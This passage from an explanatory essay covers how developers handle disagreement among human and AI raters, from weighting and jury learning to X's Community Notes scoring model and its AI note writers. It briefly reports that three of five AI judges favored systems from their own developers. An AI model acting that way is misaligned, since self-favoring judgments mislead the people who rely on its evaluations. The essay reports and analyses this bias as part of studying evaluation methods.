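Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to recover raters' reasons as well. They record which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, each text contains, then learn which concepts lead a given rater to label a text unsafe. The resulting rules predicted the labels of AI raters with more than 80% accuracy. On the human ratings in DICES, the method showed that demographic groups prioritized different safety problems.

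A developer could use such rules to distinguish a misunderstood task from a vague policy or a difference in values. For example, a rater who flags every conversation in which the user mentions a weapon may be judging the user's question when the task was to judge the AI's answer. But neither the labels nor a rule inferred from them can show whether a rater missed a coded insult or noticed it and didn't mind.

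### Choosing whose views count

Weighting is the simplest way to make a panel represent a population. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. In a population that is 60% conservative and 40% liberal, the article that conservatives rate 3 and liberals rate 5 would average 3.8. A panel of 5 conservatives and 20 liberals would give it an average of 4.6, which is 0.8 too high. Weighting each conservative by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each liberal by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 corrects the average to 3.8.

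Weighting makes the average noisier, because the result then depends heavily on five people. The effective number of raters is usually calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 625/50, or 12.5. If individual noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, the noise in the average rises from 0.30 to 0.42. Weighting is still worthwhile, because it reduces the total error from 0.85 to 0.42. With only one conservative on the panel, that person's rating would carry 60% of the weight.

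Population-aligned instance replication, proposed in 2025, adjusts training data by copying ratings from underrepresented groups until the groups' proportions match those in the population.

Weighting can only correct for characteristics the developer has recorded, which may not include the attitudes that drive the ratings. If the question is factual, weighting may move the answer away from the truth, because the larger group may be wrong.

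Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the developer choose more directly whose judgments count. A model learns to predict how each rater would label a new text, based on the text and the rater's past labels and demographic group. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system combines the predicted votes of jurors who fit that description.

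Suppose the model predicts that group A will give a comment an average toxicity score of 0.62 and group B will give it 0.42. The platform removes anything above 0.50. A jury with six members from each group gives 0.52, so the platform removes the comment. A jury with four members from A and eight from B gives 0.49, so the comment stays up.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications in Gordon and colleagues' work. Most decisions therefore didn't depend on who was on the jury. The method can't determine which jury was right in the cases that did, but it makes the choice of jury visible. With ordinary majority voting, that choice depends on who happened to sign up for the work.

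The predictions may also be wrong. Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding raters' demographic groups to a model that already had those raters' past labels didn't improve its predictions. A simulated jury could therefore represent the particular people in the dataset much better than it represents their groups.

### Asking raters to answer for another group

A developer who can't recruit enough conservatives could ask liberals how conservatives would rate an item, a method called vicarious annotation. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues studied this method in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), using 2,338 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Raters said whether each comment offended them and whether it would offend people with other political affiliations.

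The table shows how well these guesses agreed with the other group's own ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Group whose ratings people guessed | Democrats' guesses | Republicans' guesses | Independents' guesses | Agreement within the group itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | – | 0.140 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Republicans | 0.127 | – | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| Independents | 0.145 | 0.171 | – | 0.208 |

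Independents were the best at guessing other groups' ratings, and Democrats were the worst. Independents' guesses about how Democrats would rate matched Democrats' ratings about as well as Democrats' ratings matched each other. Pandita and colleagues suggest that a developer with a small budget could use Independents to approximate both parties' ratings.

However, it isn't clear that asking raters to guess achieved anything. Independents' ratings of what offended them personally agreed with everyone else's at 0.178, about as well as their guesses did. Republicans' personal ratings agreed at 0.154 and Democrats' at 0.148, again close to their guesses. Independents may have scored higher simply because their views are nearer the middle. Most of the differences between groups were also too small to rule out chance.

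Even a good guesser can miss what a group would notice. Pandita and colleagues warn about dog whistles, coded insults that most people don't recognize. Raters outside the target group may miss the insult themselves, so their guess about the group's reaction would miss it too.

Vicarious ratings could still help explain an offset. A Republican who calls a comment harmless but expects Democrats to find it offensive has probably noticed what might offend and judged it differently. A Republican who wrongly expects Democrats to find it harmless too may have missed something, and an explanation is more likely to change that rating.

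### Should datasets keep the disagreement?

NUTMEG and jury learning both belong to perspectivism, a movement to collect and model ratings in ways that preserve differences between raters instead of merging them into one label. Xu and Jurgens describe how the field has moved from predicting a consensus label to predicting the ratings of individuals, then of groups, and most recently the whole distribution of opinion.

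Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025. They argue that a dataset's "ground truth" is largely the product of earlier decisions about who can do the work, what they get paid for and how to settle disagreements. For example, workers who fear losing pay may guess what the client wants, which makes their ratings agree more than their opinions do. Standard agreement scores also rise when a developer removes dissenters. One study in the review found that 42% of experiments had dropped small demographic categories before analyzing the data. When this happens, the final dataset can't show whether people in those categories judged the items differently.

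Keeping separate ratings also has a practical advantage, because a developer can merge them later in any way but cannot recover them from a merged label.

Critics object that using group labels stereotypes people. In Sap and colleagues' study, most of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts was among people with similar politics, so a model that gives all conservatives one answer would misrepresent many of them. Xu and Jurgens warn that the risk is greatest with broad categories and little data, where a model meant to amplify a minority's views may reproduce a stereotype of that minority.

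Munir and colleagues largely agree with this objection, even though they favor keeping disagreement. They call age, gender and race poor substitutes for experience, and would rather match raters to items about things they have lived through. Another reply is to group raters by how they rate, which avoids demographic labels. But Chew and colleagues warned that such groups may differ in expertise rather than perspective.

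Some disagreement is also just error. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A system trained on every rating will learn from these errors too. In the politeness experiment with NUTMEG, cleaned labels worked better than raw ones.

Removing careless raters without also removing sincere dissenters is hard when agreement is the only measure of quality. Pandita and colleagues tried removing the raters who agreed least with others. In a dataset of social media comments, this removed twelve Republicans, three Democrats and two Independents, and agreement among Republican men rose from 0.155 to 0.372. The Republicans removed may have been careless, or they may have held unusual but sincere views. Asking the same people to rate some items again would help distinguish the two, because careless raters tend to contradict themselves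 while sincere dissenters tend to repeat their answers.

Finally, a system often has to act on one answer, as when a platform decides whether to leave a comment online. Perspectivists can reply that the platform should preserve the disagreement until it decides, then apply a rule it is willing to defend. If a model predicts that 30% of readers would find a comment seriously offensive, a children's site might hide it and a political forum might show it. Ivey and colleagues suggest training separate models for different audiences, but this works only when each audience can have its own system.

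This reply is reasonable, but somebody still has to choose the rule. Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness tests in this field measure how results differ between groups without defining which result would be fair.

The case for perspectivism is strongest when a developer wants to know what a population thinks, and much weaker for facts. Whether a court case exists doesn't depend on who is asked, although Munir and colleagues treat the idea of a single truth as a fallacy. Disagreement about such a fact is a useful warning that some raters are wrong, but it doesn't give developers a reason to preserve both answers as true.

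### Adding bias and noise separately

Real ratings contain both bias and noise, so researchers have used simulations to add each separately. Random errors in training labels should average out, as they do across a large panel of raters, while systematic errors should remain.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tested this with simulated people. A language model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a CEO, and rated 2,000 AI answers from 0 to 10. Ten AI judges scored the same answers on qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. The researchers then trained a system to predict the characters' ratings from the judges' scores. With clean data, it explained about 58% of the variation in those ratings.

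They then corrupted some of the characters' ratings in three ways:

- **Random noise** of up to three points in either direction.
- **Systematic bias**, with a character always rating up to two points too high or too low.
- **Scale compression**, which squeezed the ratings into the range from 2 to 8.

With random noise in 30% of the data, the system still explained more than 50% of the variation. Systematic bias and compression did more harm, and the share explained fell below 40% when they affected half the data. The random errors were larger, so error size doesn't explain the difference.

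The measure of success explains part of it. Compression moves a 10 down to an 8 but leaves the answers in the same order, so it might do little harm if the ratings are only used to pick the better of two answers. An offset that varies from answer to answer would be worse, because it can change the order.

The same experiment also shows how a systematic difference can turn into noise. For each answer, the researchers used a rating from one randomly chosen character, and the system had no information about which one. A child's consistent preference for simple answers then looked like random variation. Developers do something similar whenever they discard raters' identities. When the researchers instead used the average of all 14 characters' ratings as the target, the share of variation explained rose to about 70%.

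*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) used panels of three AI judges that rated answers on several qualities at once. The researchers replaced a share of the individual scores with bad ones, instead of corrupting the training data. They then compared the ordinary average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores.

On HelpSteer 2, a dataset rated by trained people, replacing 30% of the scores with random extremes produced a typical error of 1.45 points for the average and 1.18 for the geometric median. When 40% of cases had values far outside the scale, the average was off by thousands of points and the geometric median by about nine. The two methods differed much less under milder corruption, such as replacing scores with zeros.

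For comparison, the researchers replaced scores with the correct answer plus random noise. The pooled scores became more accurate as they replaced more of them, and the ordinary average did slightly better than the median. This improvement shows that the noisy scores were better than the judges' real ones. The test confirms that averaging handles unbiased errors well, but it doesn't show what happens when more noise is added to existing judgments.

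A median also handles group offsets poorly. If three raters score an item 3 and two score it 6, the median is 3 and the average is 4.2. Ignoring the two high scores is right if they are errors. But if they come from a group that makes up 40% of the population, and the developer wants to know what the population thinks, 4.2 is the right answer and the median leaves out the minority's view. If everyone on the panel shares the same offset, neither method can remove it.

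### Do AI judges solve the problem?

AI judges can reduce noise, since they don't get tired and a developer can buy thousands of their ratings cheaply. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI models judge 4,000 pairs of answers on which a user of the website Chatbot Arena had already voted. They then checked how many judgments it took to tell which of two AI systems people preferred overall. With Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge, 25 judgments were enough for 22 of the 23 comparisons with a clear human preference. Eight of them took 50 or more human votes.

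More judgments didn't help when a judge's preferences differed from people's. GPT-6 Luna failed to settle on the human choice in 16 of the 23 comparisons, even with up to 100 judgments per comparison. In the three-part model, these judges have little noise but have their own offsets. Three of the five judges also favored systems from their own developers.

Asking the same judge several times adds very little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly the errors of repeated votes correlate. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and around 0.7 for the MiniMax models. The number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is roughly

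n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

so five votes are worth about 1.04 at a correlation of 0.95, and 1.3 at 0.7. The accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model went from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

Mixing different models helps more, but Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also did worse than they would have with independent errors. Acharya and colleagues found that accuracy improved up to about three judges and then leveled off. They attribute the plateau to correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges' scores. Two perfect judges would correlate at 1, so these correlations alone don't prove that the judges share errors. The plateau is more direct evidence, although a fourth judge would add only a little even if the errors were independent.

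AI judges also tend to agree with each other more than with people. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, combined four AI models with five prompts to make 20 AI raters, who judged whether 2,459 YouTube replies were rational. Most of the raters matched the human labels about 85% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all 20 would have matched the human label on about 4% of replies, and at least 13 would have matched on nearly every reply. The actual figures were about 20% and 80%. This pattern was consistent with a shared AI opinion with some random variation around it.

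This affected the researchers' conclusions. The human labels showed no clear relation between satire videos and rational replies, but most of the AI raters' labels did. Choosing the AI rater with the best standard accuracy score didn't help, and for rationality the better-scoring raters were further from the human result. These models are now old, so the size of the bias may have changed, but the test would work equally well on newer ones.

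Han and Kim found a similar pattern with more recent models. On 15.8% of battles, all three of their low-cost judges disagreed with the human voter, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. They also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which the voter agreed with twelve unanimous AI judges only 60.6% of the time.

But each battle had only one human vote, so the voter may have been the one who differed from most people. In a rough calculation, if a quarter of voters chose an answer that most people would reject, and each judge independently got about 15% of battles wrong, all three judges would disagree with the voter about 16% of the time. Voter noise alone could therefore explain the whole result, even if the judges shared no errors. Han and Kim recognize this problem. They note that the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion on overall comparisons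 between systems, where voter noise averages out.

Having AI models answer as different kinds of people doesn't clearly restore the missing variety either. Xu and Jurgens report that the models' answers depend heavily on the prompt, understate real differences between people, and may exaggerate stereotypes.

A better use of AI judges is to combine many of their ratings with a smaller number of human ones, which Stolwijk and colleagues mention as a way to correct the bias. Suppose an AI judge labels 30% of 10,000 comments offensive. In a random sample of 500 that people also rated, the AI labels 31% offensive and the people label 25%. Subtracting the six-point difference gives an estimate of 24% for the whole set. This removes the AI's average offset relative to those people but keeps any offset the people have. If all 500 comments went to raters from one group, the corrected figure would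 estimate that group's view.

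## Community Notes: a deployed system that requires agreement across opposed raters

X (formerly Twitter) applies a statistical model of group disagreement to live ratings in its Community Notes program. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, usually with links to sources, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Models such as NUTMEG instead keep a separate answer for each group.

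The program began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and its early ratings show why X doesn't just count votes. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that Democrats rated 83.1% of other Democrats' notes helpful but 43.3% of Republicans' notes. Republicans rated 87.1% of other Republicans' notes helpful but 25.9% of Democrats' notes. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in the notes, since contributors chose what to write about and what to rate.

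Contributors were still useful as fact-checkers despite their partisan motives. They mostly targeted posts from the other side, but when professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that contributors had flagged, in 86% of cases at least one professional agreed that the tweet was misleading.

### How the score works

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the scoring model. It counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and a not helpful one as 0, and predicts each rating as

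predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean reflects how readily people give helpful ratings overall. The rater intercept is higher for generous raters. The rater factor is a person's position on a single scale of viewpoints, and the note factor shows which end of that scale the note appeals to. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when their signs differ. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

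X's software estimates all the intercepts and factors together from the ratings, without asking raters for their politics. People who tend to like the same notes therefore get similar factors. In practice the factor scale is largely political. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe negative factors as left-leaning and positive ones as right-leaning.

In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear. A note at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and notes in between needed more ratings. The official documentation, revised in Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), now describes several versions of the model that run on different regions and topics, and a higher threshold for a note if surprisingly many raters call it incorrect.

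### Two notes with nearly the same average

Suppose the global mean is 0.20, all rater intercepts are zero, and four in five raters have a factor of +1, while the rest have a factor of −1. Note A has an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of 0. Note B has an intercept of 0.10 and a factor of 0.55.

| | Rating from the +1 side | Rating from the −1 side | Average of all ratings | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
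| Note A | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Note B | 0.85 | −0.25 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The averages are almost equal, but with a threshold of 0.40 X would show only Note A. (A linear model can predict a rating below 0, although nobody can give one. If the −1 side gave Note B a 0, its average would be 0.68, and it would beat Note A in a simple vote.)

The global mean plus the note intercept is the average rating that a panel split evenly between the two sides would give, which is 0.65 for Note A and 0.30 for Note B. The model therefore roughly reproduces the average of a balanced panel, where opposite offsets cancel, without requiring equal numbers of raters from each side.

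The model is also designed to keep note intercepts low. The fitting software penalizes large intercepts and factors, and in 2022 it penalized intercepts five times as heavily. Suppose ten people on the +1 side all rate a note 1. Their ratings are 0.80 above the global mean, which either the intercept or the factor could explain. The total penalty is smallest when the factor accounts for five-sixths of that 0.80, so the intercept is only about 0.13 and the note stays hidden. If five of the ten were on the −1 side, a factor couldn't explain their shared approval, and the intercept would be well above 0.40.

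In terms of the three-part model, the product of the two factors absorbs a group offset that varies from note to note. If one side rates every note more generously, the rater intercepts absorb the difference. But a shared error stays in the note intercept, because a false note that both sides like gets the same kind of ratings as a good one. Wojcik and colleagues, for example, dropped three high-scoring notes from a survey because the notes contained factual errors.

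The single scale also captures only one division among raters. Adding a second factor barely improved the predictions in 2022, but doctors and laypeople, for example, could still disagree about a medical note for reasons mostly unrelated to politics.

### Filtering an offset or reducing it

The scoring model doesn't change the raters' opinions, so the two sides are still 1.10 points apart on Note B after the calculation. X keeps this offset out of what it publishes by not publishing the note.

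Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users outside the program to compare notes chosen by the new rule with notes chosen by an older one, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful. The share who found the chosen notes at least somewhat helpful rose from 71% under the old rule to 75% under the new one among Democrats, and from 35% to 47% among Republicans. The gap between the parties fell from 36 points to 28 because people were looking at different notes, though the 47% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

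Whether notes bring people closer together is a separate question, and a later wave of the survey gives some evidence on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to see a misleading tweet either alone or with a note, then asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim and with the note's. Their regression results imply these shares:

| Agreed with | Democrats, no note | Democrats, note | Republicans, no note | Republicans, note |
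|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tweet's claim | 33% | 22% | 27% | 19% |
| The note's claim | 38% | 72% | 36% | 54% |

Notes made members of both parties less likely to believe the tweet, and the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant. But Democrats moved much further towards the note's own claim than Republicans did, which widened the gap between the parties on that claim from 2 points without the note to 18 points with it.

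The survey respondents were readers, so their answers don't show how sources affect the volunteers who rate notes. But the survey shows that a note can pass a test of cross-party appeal and still persuade one party more than the other. Some notes in this wave scored slightly below the threshold for public display, so the published ones might do better.

Notes also change behavior. In a separate test on the live site, people randomly assigned to see notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts they were attached to. The published results don't break this effect down by political party.

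### Do less biased sources get better ratings?

In the largest field study of sources, *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) analyzed 41,128 notes and 2.8 million ratings from October 2022 to June 2023. Notes with a link had 2.70 times the odds of being rated helpful, after adjusting for features of the note and the post. If 40% of raters would find a note helpful without a link, this would correspond to 64% with one.

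The political slant of the source mattered far less. The researchers took bias scores from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which covered about half the links. Notes linking to highly biased sites were about 7% less likely to be rated helpful than notes linking to sites with little bias. Left-leaning sources lowered ratings by 3.8% and right-leaning ones by 1.5%.

Solovev and Pröllochs conclude that the platform's rating mechanism penalizes one-sidedness. Their data support a weaker claim, because they pooled all raters. A 7% drop could mean that both sides slightly dislike biased sources. It could also mean that one side strongly dislikes them while the other likes them, which would be a group offset. They also studied raw ratings, not note intercepts, so the result describes raters and doesn't test the scoring model.

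Raters didn't consistently favor authoritative sources either. Notes that cited professional fact-checkers did best, but notes that cited social media posts came close behind, and notes that cited scientific papers did worse than average. A screenshot or an earlier post may settle what a politician said more quickly than a paper settles a medical question.

The main problem is that writers chose their own sources. When a public record clearly contradicts a claim, the correction is easy to document and easy to make persuasive, so notes with good links might have done well even without them. The ratings also don't show whether anyone opened the links. To learn whether sources narrow the gap between left and right, X would have to show the same note to randomly chosen raters from both sides, with its link, without it, or with a link to a different outlet. The experiment with shared links is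 closer to this, but its raters were paid workers judging news articles.

### Notes written by AI

X announced on July 1, 2025 that outside developers could build AI note writers. The AI notes would appear only "if found helpful by people from different perspectives", according to the announcement quoted by The Week (2025). The first AI writer started that September. Human volunteers rate AI notes under the same scoring rules as human-written notes, and the rating form labels them as AI-written.

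Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the program, explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* how X controls the supply of AI-written notes. A new AI writer first has to pass automated checks on 50 notes, which test for working links, abuse and opinionated language. Its daily quota then depends on its "hit rate", the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, as a share of all its notes. Undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings don't count against it. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

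The share of notes written by AI grew quickly. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. By June 2026, the program's own AI writer alone was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed.

R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes earned helpful status, more than double the rate for human notes. Li and Bakker found the opposite when they compared notes on the same posts, where 13% of their own AI writer's notes earned that status and 18% of human notes did. The choice of posts probably explains much of the conflict. People can write notes on obscure posts that few others will see, while AI writers receive posts that users have already questioned. On the same posts, Li and Bakker's AI notes were at a disadvantage because they usually arrived later. They had a median of 22 ratings, compared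 with 51 for human notes, and the scoring model's penalty lowers the intercepts of notes with few ratings.

Individual ratings avoid some of this problem. Li and Bakker analyzed 108,169 of them, on 1,614 AI notes and 1,332 human notes. Their model implies these average ratings, on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
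| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.01 |

All three groups rated the AI notes at least as highly as the human ones, which Li and Bakker describe as broader acceptance across ideologies, but the gain on the right is small enough to be chance. The AI notes were better liked but divided left and right more, with a gap of about 0.11, compared with about 0.03 on the human notes.

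The choice of sources may be part of the reason. The AI notes cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes several times as often as human notes did, while human notes relied heavily on posts from X itself. The AI's sources scored higher for factual accuracy on average, and raters praised its sourcing more often. If right-leaning raters trust those outlets less, they would gain less from the links. But the AI notes were also longer and carried an AI label, and raters more often judged them unnecessary because they corrected a joke or an opinion. Any of these differences could have affected the two sides differently.

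Raters catch some of the AI's mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review found one AI note that placed an event in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and the volunteer raters didn't approve it. Subtler errors are a greater risk, because one AI writer now supplies half of the notes X shows, and raters on both sides could overlook the same omission.

In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how X's AI model, Grok, drafts a note and then revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. An objection from one side can therefore change the note's wording or evidence, whereas in the ordinary system it would only lower the note's score. In principle, this could turn some notes like B into notes like A.

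### What the design gives up

The rule hides accurate notes that only one side accepts. In the example above, if every rater on the +1 side gave an entirely accurate note a 1 and every rater on the −1 side gave it a 0, its intercept would be only 0.30. Most notes in the 2022 data were highly polarized. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that the system could fail on contentious political topics and, in an extreme case, work well only on trivial ones, but they say it had produced good notes on politics and health.

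AI writers may strengthen this tendency. The program's writer uses one model to pick posts likely to end up with a helpful note, and another to delete its notes when early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues present this as a way to save volunteers' time, and it does, since the writer produced half of the published notes using 22% of all ratings. But a note that splits left and right is unlikely to be published, so this selection could steer the writer away from the subjects on which the groups disagree most.

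Requiring agreement also delays notes. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will show it, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. Even the fastest feed of posts for AI writers delivers the typical post about three hours after publication, and the feed with the most-requested posts takes about ten hours. Many people will have read the post by then.

Requiring both sides to agree makes it hard for one side to force a note through but easy for it to block one. If half the raters on the −1 side switched to giving Note A a 0, its intercept would fall from 0.45 to about 0.29, and X would take it down. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note on one of his posts. The note had earned helpful status in about three hours and lost it after about a day. The timing doesn't prove the campaign was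 responsible, but the reporters found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another had urged subscribers to vote on notes.

The 2022 system had some protection against this. It ignored raters whose early votes matched notes' provisional status less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar test for note authors together removed about half of all raters. Filtering raters by agreement can stop people who vote against everything from the other side, but it can also remove sincere dissenters, leaving each side represented by the people who were already most likely to agree.
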